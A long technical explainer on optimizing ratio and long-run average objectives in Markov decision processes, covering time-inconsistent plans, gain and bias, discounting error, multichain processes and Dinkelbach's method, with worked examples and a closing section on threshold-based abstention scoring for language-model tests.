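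**An equilibrium** plan comes from treating the agent at each moment as a separate player in a game. *Time-Inconsistent Control Theory with Finance Applications* takes this approach to problems such as balancing the mean and variance of a portfolio. In Björk and Murgoci (2014), *A theory of Markovian time-inconsistent stochastic control in discrete time*, the solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's action is the best response to what all the later players will do. They find it with an extended version of the Bellman equation, which is a system of nonlinear equations. The agent will carry out the resulting plan without anyone binding it to do so. In the example, the agent takes the routine job and gets a ratio of 2.40. It would give up as much as 0.10 of its pay at the start to have the slow job removed from its options.

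An equilibrium is not necessarily the plan with the best ratio, and in large problems an equilibrium may not exist. With finitely many actions and a fixed last step, we can always find one by working backward. For more general problems, Björk and Murgoci left open whether one exists. Bayraktar and Han (2023) later proved in *Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time* that an equilibrium exists under a compactness condition on the objective.

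**Holding the price fixed** gives the same ratio as commitment, but lets the agent reconsider its plan at any time. The agent charges itself 2.50 for every hour, both before and after the chance event, so it never has a reason to change its plan. The designer has to find this price first (a later section covers how), but it does not have to be exact. Gul and Lantto observe that any utility level between the values of two lotteries is enough to compare them. They add that such a level is hard to find only when the two values are close, and then a wrong choice matters little. In the example, any price between 2.40 and 2.50 leads the agent to enter the run and take the quick job. If the agent learns that the model was wrong, perhaps because lucky runs now earn less, the designer has to work out a new price.

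For most designers, the fixed penalty per hour is the best of these responses. When runs share a budget, the penalty represents the reward an hour could earn elsewhere, which one bad start does not change. If there is only one run and no other use for the time, the expected ratio or a plain sum usually fits the goal better, and both are consistent.

### Why the conflict disappears in endless runs

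The reversal in the job example happens because the agent looks ahead only to the end of the current run. Suppose instead that after an unlucky start, the agent knows more runs will follow and that it will take the quick job whenever it is unlucky again. Each further run adds an expected 2.5 to its pay and 1 hour to its time. The table gives the ratio of expectations from the moment of arrival.

| Further runs | Quick job now | Slow job now |
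|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 2.36 | 2.33 |

With three or more further runs, the quick job is better on arrival too, but an agent near the end of a limited series would still switch to the slow job. If the series instead has a constant chance of continuing after each run, the agent always has the same expected number of runs ahead of it. The quick job is then best at every decision if that chance is greater than 2/3, which gives more than two further runs on average.

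For an unlimited horizon, we can show that the conflict disappears in every unichain process, provided the denominator keeps growing. Under a stationary policy π, let x(s, a) be the visit frequency, the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The policy's long-run ratio is

Σ x(s, a)n(s, a) / Σ x(s, a)d(s, a).

In a unichain process, neither these frequencies nor the policy's ratio depends on the starting state, so the best ratio, λ*, is the same from every state. Ma and colleagues use the same property of average rewards in ergodic processes, where every policy keeps returning to every state.

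The totals the agent has already accumulated do not matter either. If they are C for the numerator and B for the denominator, the ratio after T more steps is (C + N_T)/(B + D_T), where N_T and D_T are the totals from those steps. As D_T grows without limit, the effect of C and B vanishes. An agent that recalculates the best ratio later, from any state and with any accumulated totals, therefore gets the same λ*. It applies the same penalty per unit of the denominator, so it has no reason to change its policy.

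A single choice has no effect on a long-run average, so the agent cannot use the ratio alone to decide what to do on a single occasion. Taking the slow job once leaves the long-run ratio at 2.50, but taking it after every unlucky start lowers the ratio to 2.33. Subtracting 2.50 for each hour lets the agent decide each occasion separately, because the slow job then always scores 0.5 less than the quick one.

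The unichain condition is necessary for this argument. Suppose the chance event happens only once and determines all later cycles. A lucky agent earns 4 an hour forever, while an unlucky one chooses between the quick and slow jobs in every cycle. After K cycles, all the expected totals are K times as large as in the original example, so the ratios are unchanged. However long the process continues, the quick job is still better at the start, by 2.50 to 2.33, and the slow job is still better on arrival, by 1.50 to 1.00.

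## Objectives stated as a fraction of time

On an endless run, the share of time a plant spends in a safe state only makes sense as a limit. Let r(s) be 1 if state s is safe and 0 if it is not, and suppose that all steps last equally long. The long-run average of a policy that starts in state s is

g(s) = lim (1/T) · E[r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1})] as T → ∞.

The standard name for this number is the policy's gain.

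A reward of 1/T per safe step works over a fixed horizon, but an endless run has no fixed T. Counting safe steps does not work either, because the count is infinite whether a plant is safe 99 percent of the time or 1 percent of the time. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe two early responses to this problem. In 1960 Howard divided the total reward by the number of steps, and in 1962 Blackwell used discounting.

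A discounted sum is finite, and multiplying it by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The result is a weighted fraction of time spent safe, with the largest weight on the first step. If γ is 0.99, the first 100 of infinitely many steps carry 63 percent of the weight.

This weighted share is also a ratio of expectations. If we read discounting as a constant chance 1 − γ of stopping after each step, runs last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Multiplying the expected number of safe steps by 1 − γ is therefore the same as dividing it by the expected number of steps.

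### Gain and bias

Consider a machine that is either running, which counts as safe, or broken. It fails with probability 0.01 per step if the operator runs it carefully and 0.05 if the operator runs it fast. Once broken, it recovers with probability 0.5 per step. In the long run, failures and recoveries must balance. If p is the probability of failure and x is the share of time the machine is running, then xp = 0.5(1 − x), so

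x = 0.5/(0.5 + p).

The safe share is 0.980 for careful running and 0.909 for fast running.

Larger problems have too many policies to compare one by one, so we need an equation that plays the role of the Bellman equation. For a unichain process, it is

g + h(s) = maxₐ [r(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)].

Here g is the best gain, which is the same from every state, and h(s) is the bias of state s. The bias is the total number of safe steps the agent gains or loses by starting in s, compared with collecting g at every step. In place of a discount factor, the equation subtracts g for each step, just as the previous section subtracted a fixed price of 2.50 for each hour.

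For the machine under careful running, the equation becomes

- g + h(running) = 1 + 0.99 h(running) + 0.01 h(broken)
- g + h(broken) = 0.5 h(running) + 0.5 h(broken)

The solution has g = 0.980 and h(running) − h(broken) = 1.96. This difference is the expected loss from a breakdown, which lasts two steps on average, with each step falling 0.98 short of the long-run average. Running the machine fast for one step adds 0.04 to the chance of a breakdown, so it loses 0.04 · 1.96 ≈ 0.08 safe steps on average. Running fast has no benefit under this objective, so careful running is optimal.

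The equation only determines the difference between the two biases. The usual convention sets their average, weighted by the time spent in each state, to zero, so the bias is 0.04 for a running machine and −1.92 for a broken one. With these values, the expected number of safe steps over a long run of T steps is close to gT + h(s). For 1,000 steps, that is 980.4 if the machine starts running and 978.5 if it starts broken.

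### How discounting distorts a time share

The gain and bias also show how far a discounted sum is from the long-run share. Dewanto and Gallagher give Blackwell's expansion of the discounted value V(s),

V(s) = g/(1 − γ) + h(s) + e,

where e vanishes as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives g plus an error of about (1 − γ)h(s), which shrinks to zero. The table shows the discounted share for the carefully run machine.

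| γ | Starts running | Starts broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.331 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.805 |
| 0.99 | 0.981 | 0.961 |
| 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| Long-run share | 0.980 | 0.980 |

These errors do not change the operator's decision, because careful running is better at every discount factor. But they can change a decision that gives up safe time now for a higher share of it later. Suppose an old machine can only run fast, and the operator can have it refitted only at the start. The refit takes 50 unsafe steps, after which the machine can run carefully. The refit raises the long-run share of safe time from 0.909 to 0.980, so it is worthwhile.

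With γ = 0.99, the discounted share is 0.99⁵⁰ · 0.981 = 0.593 with the refit and 0.911 without it, so the operator refuses the refit. With γ = 0.999, the shares are 0.933 and 0.909, so the operator accepts it. The decision changes at about γ = 0.9985. If the refit took 5,000 steps instead of 50, γ would have to be above 0.99998 for the operator to accept it, so no single discount factor gives the right decision for every machine.

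However, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that each finite process has a discount factor threshold above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted sum also has the best long-run average. They also derive an upper bound on the threshold for processes whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. Unlike earlier reductions of this kind, theirs requires no assumptions about how the process moves between states.

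If the designer has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, how close γ should be to 1 depends on the amount of data. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, analyze a method that draws n samples for each state and action, builds an estimated model and solves the discounted problem in it. They set the horizon 1/(1 − γ) in proportion to √n. With 100 times as much data, the horizon becomes ten times longer and the guaranteed bound on the error in the long-run average becomes ten times smaller. They prove that, up to a constant factor, no method that fixes its sample sizes in advance can have a better worst-case guarantee.

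The constant is large, though, and Zurek and Chen did not try to reduce it. For our two-state machine, their formula requires more than a billion samples per state and action to guarantee an error below 0.07, which is roughly the gap between careful and fast running. The result is therefore useful for choosing how γ should grow with the data, but not for deciding how much data to collect.

This choice of γ also requires an upper limit on the range of the biases, which is 1.96 for the machine. Solving the estimated model directly for its long-run average avoids this requirement. The guarantee then depends on the diameter, which is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest route. The machine's diameter is 20, because it takes 20 steps on average to fail even when it runs fast.

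### Choices that cannot be undone

The single equation for g and h assumes that the best gain is the same from every state. This assumption fails when an action can cause permanent damage. Suppose a robot works at a site where it is safe 94 percent of the time. It can cross a mountain pass to a valley where it would always be safe, but with probability 0.05 it falls on the way and is never safe again.

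Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, study processes of this kind. Finding the best policy now takes two equations. The first compares the gains of the places where an action may lead:

g(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′).

The second equation includes the bias and maximizes only over the actions that achieve the maximum in the first. For the robot, crossing has an expected gain of 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.95, compared with 0.94 for staying, so the robot should cross.

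Yu and Heidt say that their learning algorithms are the first for such processes in general that need almost no model and do not rely on discounting. The basic algorithm divides the states into regions where the agent can always get back to where it was. It learns the best gain in each region and then works out whether to stay or leave. It converges to the best gain, but the designer has to know in advance which transitions are possible. That is reasonable for a machine with a known layout but harder for a robot in unfamiliar terrain. Checking whether the simpler theory applies can also be hard. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that deciding whether a process is unichain is NP-hard even if the designer knows all its probabilities.

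### What the long-run average leaves out

A plant that is unsafe for its first million steps and safe afterward has a long-run share of safe time equal to 1. The share is 0.5 after two million steps and 0.99 after 100 million, so the limit is correct, but people may not survive the unsafe period to benefit from it. Under this objective, the plant still ranks above a carefully run machine that is safe 98 percent of the time from the start.

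The standard criticism of the long-run average as a criterion, according to *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017), is that improvements over any finite number of periods do not affect it. The designer therefore cannot rely on it to get anything done promptly. If the operator of the old machine could order the refit at any time, ordering it today and ordering it in a million steps would have the same gain of 0.980, and only never ordering it would be worse. Von Essen and Jobstmann deliberately give their long-run ratio the same property by discarding any finite opening stretch of the run.

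A finite stretch of good steps also has no effect on the long-run share, however long it lasts. A plant with a one-in-a-billion chance per step of entering a permanently unsafe state has a long-run share of 0, although it can expect about a billion safe steps first. Without this risk, its share would be 1. Discounting errs in the other direction, because the permanent danger then has almost no effect. With γ = 0.999, the plant's discounted share is 0.999999.

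Agents that learn as they act are especially likely to have poor early results that the average doesn't show. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) considers an operator who knows only that the true transition probabilities belong to a certain set. A policy that never stops exploring can achieve the best guaranteed average while its total shortfall grows without limit. If it loses √T safe steps in the first T steps, it loses 1,000 in the first million and 10,000 in the first 100 million, but the share lost falls from 0.001 to 0.0001.

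Wang and Si construct a policy whose expected shortfall stays below a fixed limit, no matter how long it runs. The policy acts as if the worst model in the set were true and keeps testing whether the data fit that model. When the test rejects the model, the policy switches to an ordinary learning method for the rest of that stage. Each stage is longer than the last, and false alarms become rarer.

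The long-run average may not exist if the agent's behavior depends on the time step. One example is the run from von Essen and Jobstmann whose alternating blocks double in length. If each block were ten times as long as the one before, the share of safe time would swing between 1/11 and 10/11. We can still use the lower limit as a cautious score and the upper limit as a generous one. In a known finite process, the best achievable value is the same for both, and some stationary policy attains it, so a designer can rule out policies whose average keeps swinging without lowering the best achievable value.

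### An average of 0.95 has two meanings

The carefully run machine has the same long-run share on every run, except for a set of runs with probability zero. The robot's expected share is 0.95, but no single run has that share. On 95 percent of runs the robot is eventually always safe, which gives a share of 1, and on the other 5 percent it is eventually never safe, which gives a share of 0.

*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes between seeking a high expected average and seeking a high probability that a run's average stays above some level. In its example, a file server gives a user 2,000 kB per second with probability 0.2 and 20 kB per second otherwise. The expected speed is 416 kB per second, which is a sensible measure for the administrator, but a user who needs at least 1,500 kB per second has a 20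 percent chance of getting it.

Which policy is safer can depend on the level. A plant that is safe 95 percent of the time on every run succeeds with certainty at a level of 0.90 but never at 0.97. A robot that has already chosen to cross the pass succeeds with probability 0.95 at either level.

The two goals also require different policies when there are several averages to meet at once. Suppose an inspector starts at one of two sites, wants to spend half her time at each, and loses a day whenever she travels. If only the expected shares must be one half, she can toss a coin once and stay forever at the site it picks, though she then neglects the other site on every run. If both shares must be one half on every run, she has to make her stays longer and longer so that the travel days become negligible, and this requires unlimited memory. An inspector with no memory who leaves with probability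 0.001 each day spends a fraction 0.4995 of her time at each site.

Brázdil and colleagues prove the general version of this contrast. A randomized policy with finite memory can meet any achievable set of expected averages. Meeting the levels on individual runs may take infinite memory, but a randomized policy with no memory can come arbitrarily close. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether either kind of target is achievable.

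### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is a finite window as long as the period over which someone will judge the result. Refitting the old machine takes 50 steps at the start and raises the share afterward, so it increases the overall share only if the window is longer than about 690 steps. If the designer knows only that the window will be long, one option is to look for a policy that is ahead at every sufficiently late date. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) uses this idea, called overtaking, to choose among strategies that are equally good in the limit.

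The overtaking criterion cannot always rank two choices. In an example from Jonsson, the first choice gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0, ..., while the second gives c and then 2, 0, 2, 0, .... For any c between 0 and 2, the first choice has the larger total reward after an odd number of steps and the smaller total after an even number. Averaging the difference in totals over time resolves this. The first choice leads by 1 − c on average, so it is better if c is less than 1.

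In a finite process, ranking policies by this average lead is equivalent to choosing the highest gain and breaking ties by the highest bias. Jonsson shows that several plausible conditions lead to the same choice among stationary policies. One is that an improvement in any single period matters, which the long-run average violates. Another is that swapping the rewards of two periods makes no difference. The rule is therefore natural for a designer who values every safe step equally. Under it, the operator takes an extra safe step now if doing so loses nothing later, even if the long-run share stays the same. Yu and Heidt's basic algorithm can miss such steps, and they add another that looks for policies with nearly the best bias.

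Blackwell optimality is stricter still, requiring a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy always has the best long-run average, but *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that a policy with the best long-run average may not be Blackwell optimal, even in a unichain process. If two policies each have one unsafe step and are otherwise always safe, they have the same bias, but only the one whose unsafe step comes later can be Blackwell optimal.

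Bias and Blackwell optimality help only when gains are tied. Suppose one plan has a safe share of 0.980 from the start, and another is unsafe for a million steps and then has a safe share of 0.981. Both criteria choose the second plan, although it has fewer total safe steps until about step 981 million. To rule it out, the designer needs a finite window or a separate limit on early unsafe steps, such as at most 30 expected in the first 1,000 steps. The carefully run machine meets this limit, with about 20 unsafe steps if it starts out running.

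A limit on an expected number still allows a few runs to go very badly. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to common methods for safe learning and proposes a method meant to keep the agent safe at all times. Such safety is possible only from states where some policy can avoid failure whatever happens. The machine has no such state, because even when run carefully it has a 1 percent chance of failing at every step.

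For a machine like this, the designer can instead limit the probability that the share of time it is safe falls below some level within a window. The window must be finite, because the long-run share is 0.980 with certainty and the limit would have no effect. Over 100 steps, a carefully run machine that starts in the running state has no failures with probability 0.37 and is safe less than 95 percent of the time with probability 0.08. If 0.08 is too high, the operator needs faster repairs or a more reliable machine, because careful running is the best available policy.

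## Optimizing a ratio of expectations by putting a price on the denominator

As an earlier section showed, charging the best achievable ratio, λ*, for each unit of the denominator turns the problem into an ordinary sum of rewards. A designer who does not know λ* can start with a guess and use the policy it produces to correct the price. To see why this works, let

F(λ) = max over policies of (E[N] − λE[D]).

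This is the highest expected total an agent can achieve when λ is subtracted for each unit of D. For any fixed λ, the designer can compute it with standard planning methods, because the reward at each step is n(s, a) − λd(s, a).

### Why the root of F is the best ratio

Suppose that E[D] is positive under every policy and that, for each λ, some policy maximizes E[N] − λE[D]. If we plot E[N] − λE[D] against λ, each policy gives a straight line that starts at E[N] when λ = 0 and has slope −E[D]. F(λ) is the height of the highest line at λ.

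F is decreasing. Take two prices λ < λ′, and let N′ and D′ be the expected totals of the best policy at λ′. That policy has a higher value at the lower price, so F(λ′) = N′ − λ′D′ < N′ − λD′ ≤ F(λ).

F is also convex, meaning its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. At a price halfway between λ₁ and λ₂, any policy's score is the average of its scores at λ₁ and λ₂. Those scores are at most F(λ₁) and F(λ₂), so the best score at the halfway price is at most the average of F(λ₁) and F(λ₂). The same argument works for any other weighted average of two prices.

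To find the root, rewrite a policy's score as

E[N] − λE[D] = E[D] · (E[N]/E[D] − λ).

Since E[D] is positive, the score is positive exactly when the policy's ratio is above λ. If λ is below λ*, a policy with the best ratio has a positive score, so F(λ) > 0. If λ is above λ*, every policy has a negative score, so F(λ) < 0. At λ*, the policies with the best ratio score zero and all the others score less. So λ* is the only root of F, and any policy that maximizes the score at λ* has the best ratio.

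In the job example from the first section, an agent searches for 1 hour and then finds either a type 1 job (10 for 4 hours) or a type 2 job (3 for 3 hours). At a price of λ per hour, a type 2 job is worth taking if 3 − 3λ > 0, so for prices below 1. A type 1 job is worth taking for prices below 2.5. This gives

- F(λ) = 6.5 − 4.5λ for prices up to 1, where the agent accepts both types,
- F(λ) = 5 − 3λ for prices from 1 to 2.5, where it accepts only type 1,
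- F(λ) = −λ for higher prices, where it accepts nothing.

The root is 5/3, the hourly income from accepting only type 1 jobs.

### Dinkelbach's method

We could only draw this graph because there were four policies to compare. Dinkelbach's method finds the root without listing them all:

1. Choose a starting price. The ratio of any known policy will do, and so will 0 if N is never negative.
2. Find a policy that maximizes E[N] − λE[D] at the current price.
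3. If the maximum is zero, stop, because this policy has the best ratio.
4. Otherwise, set λ to this policy's own ratio and go back to step 2.

In the job example, the method needs three rounds.

| Price λ | Best policy at this price | F(λ) | Ratio of this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accept both | 6.5 | 1.444 |
| 1.444 | Accept type 1 only | 0.667 | 1.667 |
| 1.667 | Accept type 1 only | 0 | 1.667 |

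With no charge for time, the agent takes every job and earns 1.444 an hour. When time is then charged at 1.444 an hour, a type 2 job costs 4.33 in time and pays only 3, so the agent declines it. At a price of 1.667 an hour, no policy scores above zero, and the method stops.

As long as F(λ) is positive, the chosen policy has a ratio above λ, so the price keeps rising. It can't rise past λ*, because each new price is a ratio that some policy achieves. Starting too high does little harm. For example, at a price of 3 the agent accepts nothing and earns 0 an hour, so the next price is 0 and the method continues as in the table.

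The method is Newton's method applied to F. Newton's method looks for a root by following the tangent at the current point down to zero. At price λ, the tangent to F is the line of the best policy there, whose slope is −E[D]. It reaches zero at

λ + F(λ)/E[D] = λ + (E[N] − λE[D])/E[D] = E[N]/E[D],

which is the policy's own ratio. Chen, Zheng and Xia (2025), in *Accelerated Dinkelbach Method*, credit Isbell and Marlow with first using this procedure on ratios of linear functions, and Dinkelbach with extending it to nonlinear ones in 1967.

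### How fast it converges

With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and one of them is optimal at each price. If the solver always returns such a policy, the method must stop after finitely many rounds, because the ratio rises in every round before the last. Sun and Schwarzkopf prove that the method needs at most as many rounds as there are distinct ratios. This bound is far too loose to be useful for planning, since 20 states with two actions each allow over a million policies. In their tests on inventory problems with up to 91,155 products, the method stopped after three or four rounds.

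We can see why it is so fast by comparing the policy chosen at price λ, with expected totals N and D, to the policy with the best ratio, with totals N* and D*. The chosen policy scores at least as well at price λ, so

N − λD ≥ N* − λD* = (λ* − λ)D*.

Dividing by D shows that the price rises by at least D*/D times the remaining gap, λ* − λ. In the first round of the job example, D is 4.5 hours and D* is 3, so the method must close at least two thirds of the gap, and it actually closes 87 percent. As the price approaches λ*, the chosen policy's denominator approaches D*, so each round closes nearly all of the remaining gap, which is called superlinear convergence.

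If F has a continuous second derivative, convergence is quadratic, meaning the error after each round is at most a constant times the square of the previous error. For example, suppose every job takes 4 hours and the pay is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10. At price λ, the agent accepts jobs that pay more than 4λ. For prices between 0 and 2.5, the expected pay per cycle is 5 − 0.8λ² and the expected time is 5 − 1.6λ hours. So F(λ) = 5 − 5λ + 0.8λ², and the root is 1.25.

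| Rounds completed | Price | Distance from 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.2353 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 1.24994 | 0.00006 |
| 4 | 1.250000 | 0.000000001 |

The agent ends up accepting every job that pays more than 5.

### Comparison with bisection

Bisection is a simpler way to find the root. The designer starts with one price that is too low and one that is too high, computes F halfway between them, and keeps the half of the interval in which F changes sign. In the job example with two types, no job pays more than 2.5 an hour, so the root lies between 0 and 2.5. F is positive at 1.25, negative at 1.875 and positive at 1.5625. After three rounds, bisection has narrowed the best ratio to between 1.5625 and 1.875, while Dinkelbach's method has found it exactly. The first round of bisection already produced the best policy, but the designer can't tell that from the bisection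 results.

Each round of bisection only halves the interval, so in the example with continuous pay, it would take about 30 rounds to guarantee the accuracy that Dinkelbach's method reaches in four. The number of rounds bisection needs for an exact answer may also depend on how many digits it takes to write down the problem (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2020, *An Accelerated Newton–Dinkelbach Method*). *Distributed Adaptive Signal Fusion for Fractional Programs* (2023) cites a finding that Newton's method converges faster on ratio problems.

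Bisection has two advantages, though. It needs only the sign of F, so the solver can stop as soon as it finds a policy with a positive score. It also bounds λ* from both sides, whereas Dinkelbach's method approaches it from below. Chen, Zheng and Xia describe a way to combine the two methods, which they attribute to Pardalos and Phillips. One bound comes from Dinkelbach's method, and the other from the root of a straight line through F at the two current bounds. Since F is convex, the line lies above it between them, so when we maximize a ratio the root is never below λ*. *Optimal Nudging* instead picks each new price to minimize the largest uncertainty about λ* that could remain. The number of prices it tries grows at worst with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

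Dadush and colleagues speed up Dinkelbach's method by trying a step twice as long and keeping it if it does not overshoot the root. They prove that choosing a subset of m items this way takes on the order of m log m rounds, while the best earlier bound for the ordinary method was m² log m. The difference won't matter to most designers when the ordinary method stops after four rounds.

### What can go wrong in the calculation

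The stopping rule relies on the solver finding the true maximum. Suppose that at a price of 1.444, a solver never tries declining type 2 jobs. It returns the policy of accepting both types, which scores zero at that price, so the method stops at the wrong policy. *Globally Optimal Solutions to a Class of Fractional Optimization Problems* (2023) points out that the guarantee for Dinkelbach's method in general requires a global solution in every round.

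An imperfect solver can still make progress, because any policy with a positive score has a ratio above the current price. If the solver's best score is always within ε of the maximum, we can also limit the damage. The inequality F(λ) ≥ (λ* − λ)D* gives

λ* ≤ λ + F(λ)/D*,

so if the method stops with a score of zero, the price is at most ε/D* too low. We don't know D*, but a lower limit on it is enough. In the job example, a cycle takes at least an hour, so stopping with an error of 0.05 in the score means an error of at most 0.05 in the hourly rate.

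A zero denominator causes another problem. A question-answering policy that never answers has N = 0 and D = 0, so it scores zero at every price. If this silent policy is allowed, F never falls below zero, and every price from λ* upward is a root. Starting from a low price still works because the method reaches λ*, the smallest root, first. But the silent policy ties with the best one at λ*, so the software should keep the policy from the previous round. If the starting price is too high, the solver may return the silent policy immediately, and its ratio is 0/0.

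The priced problem can also be much easier to solve than the original. In Sun and Schwarzkopf's inventory problem, whether extra stock of one product raises the ratio of margin to inventory depends on all the other products. With a fixed price on inventory, each product contributes its own margin minus its own charge, so the retailer can choose each product's stock separately.

Requiring products to be in stock for a minimum share of the time links the products again, so the method puts a second price on that requirement. With both prices, the largest problem took 9 seconds to solve, compared with about seven and a half hours for an exact solver. The second price does not guarantee the exact optimum when the choices are discrete, but the relative error in the ratio was below 0.00001 in these tests on synthetic data.

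### The price as the value of an hour

At the end of Dinkelbach's method, λ is the agent's opportunity cost, the amount it could expect to earn per hour by following its best policy instead. In the job example, a type 1 job pays 10 and uses time worth 6.67, a gain of 3.33. An hour of searching costs 1.67 and has a one-half chance of leading to that gain, so the expected gain is also 1.67. The best policy's expected net gain is therefore zero, as F(λ*) = 0 requires.

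*Optimal Nudging* describes a game with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A cautious strategy always wins but takes 100 moves. A quick one wins with probability 0.6 and takes 10 moves on average. The quick strategy earns less per game (0.2 on average, compared with 1) but more per move (0.02, compared with 0.01). Subtracting 0.02 for each move leaves the cautious strategy with 1 − 2 = −1 per game and the quick one with an average of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

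For an endless unichain process, we can build this charge into the optimality equation from the previous section. The result is the optimality equation for semi-Markov decision processes, in which actions take different amounts of time:

h(s) = maxₐ [n(s, a) − λ* d(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)].

Here d(s, a) is the expected duration of action a, and h(s) is again the bias of state s, now measured relative to some reference state. If every action takes one unit of time, λ* is the gain g, and the equation becomes the earlier one. Only the expected duration matters, so a job that takes exactly 4 hours and one that takes 2 or 6 hours with equal probability have the same charge.

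Let searching be the reference state of the job example, so h(searching) = 0. With λ* = 5/3, the equation gives

- h(facing type 1) = max(10 − 4λ*, 0) = 3.33, so the agent accepts,
- h(facing type 2) = max(3 − 3λ*, 0) = 0, so the agent declines,
- h(searching) = −λ* + ½ · 3.33 + ½ · 0 = 0, as it should.

If d measures battery wear or energy use instead of time, λ is the penalty per unit of wear or energy. However, the method maximizes only the ratio of expectations. In a single cycle of the job example, accepting both jobs gives the higher expected ratio E[N/D], but the time penalty would still lead the agent to decline type 2.

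Without a model of the environment, the designer has to estimate λ from data, which a later section covers. Another section applies the same method to Bitcoin mining.

### What the priced reward does not preserve

The reward n − λ*d has the same best policies as the ratio, but it ranks the other policies in a different order. The table shows this for the job example with λ = 5/3. The last two columns use the same λ but increase the search time from 1 hour to 4.

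| Jobs accepted | Pay per hour, 1-hour search | Score, 1-hour search | Pay per hour, 4-hour search | Score, 4-hour search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 only | 1.67 | 0 | 0.833 | −5.00 |
| Both types | 1.44 | −1.00 | 0.867 | −6.00 |
| Type 2 only | 0.60 | −2.67 | 0.273 | −7.67 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.67 | 0 | −6.67 |

With a 1-hour search, accepting only type 2 jobs earns more per hour than accepting nothing but scores lower. A policy's score is E[D] times the amount by which its ratio exceeds λ, so the same shortfall lowers the score more when the cycle is longer. Accepting only type 2 jobs earns 1.07 per hour less than the best rate over 2.5 hours, while accepting nothing earns 1.67 per hour less over only one hour.

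A learning algorithm that stops early can therefore keep the worse of two imperfect policies. Suppose a question-answering system gains 1 point for each correct answer and loses 0.9 points for every answer, right or wrong. If it gives 100 answers and gets 89 right, it scores −1. If it gives a single wrong answer, it scores −0.9. The algorithm would keep the second policy, with a precision of 0, over the first, with a precision of 0.89. Designers should compare imperfect policies by calculating their ratios directly.

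The right price also depends on the environment. With a 4-hour search, the agent should accept both types of job, because an hour of its time is worth only 0.867 and a type 2 job pays 1 an hour. At the old price, it still declines type 2 jobs and earns 0.833 an hour.

The designer can detect an outdated price by checking whether the best achievable score is still zero. Here it is −5, so the price is too high. A positive score would mean the price is too low. To correct it, the designer can restart Dinkelbach's method from the old price. The method then gives 0.833 and 0.867, and at 0.867 the best score is zero again.

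### When the designer sets the price by hand

Sometimes the designer already knows the right price for a unit of the denominator and doesn't need to search for it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, proposes such a rule for tests of language models. The test's instructions state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. The paper gives 2 as the penalty for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) has it. A penalty of 2 is correct for t = 2/3.

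This rule is a priced ratio in disguise. Let C be the number of correct answers and A the number of answers given, so A − C are wrong. The total score is

C − (t/(1 − t))(A − C) = (C − tA)/(1 − t).

Apart from the constant factor 1/(1 − t), this is N − λD for precision, with λ = t. By the rule for fixed penalties in the second section, a model should answer exactly when its chance of being right is above t. Ordinary accuracy scoring is the case t = 0. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests scored this way reward unwarranted guessing.

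Maximizing precision would require raising t to the best achievable precision, so it differs from fixing t. We can see the difference by applying Dinkelbach's method to the four questions from an earlier section, where the system's confidences are 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

| Price per answer | Answers given | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.823 |
| 0.823 | 2 | 0.945 |
| 0.945 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 0.990 | 1 | 0.990 |

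Each round, the system drops the answers that are less certain than its current average, until only the most certain one is left. With t fixed at 0.75, it gives the three answers above that threshold, as it did with a penalty of 3 in the earlier section. Fixing t avoids the excessive caution that comes from maximizing precision, but it does not guarantee any level of precision above t.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the score C − tA directly, where C is the number of correct answers and A is the number of questions answered. Divided by the total number of questions, the score equals the share answered times precision minus t, with the subtraction done first. They tested the language model Qwen3-14B on trivia questions at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was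 above the threshold.

They first took this estimate from the model itself, after calibrating it on other questions. Replacing the model's estimate with one from a separately trained selector lowered the error rate among answered questions from 23.0 to 14.5 percent and raised the share of questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 percent, an increase that a stricter threshold alone could not have produced.

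On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector scored worse than a system that never answers. Terven and colleagues had calibrated its confidence only on the first set. The threshold rule requires accurate estimates, so an answer given an 85 percent chance of being right must really have that chance. A well-chosen t does not help if the estimates are wrong.

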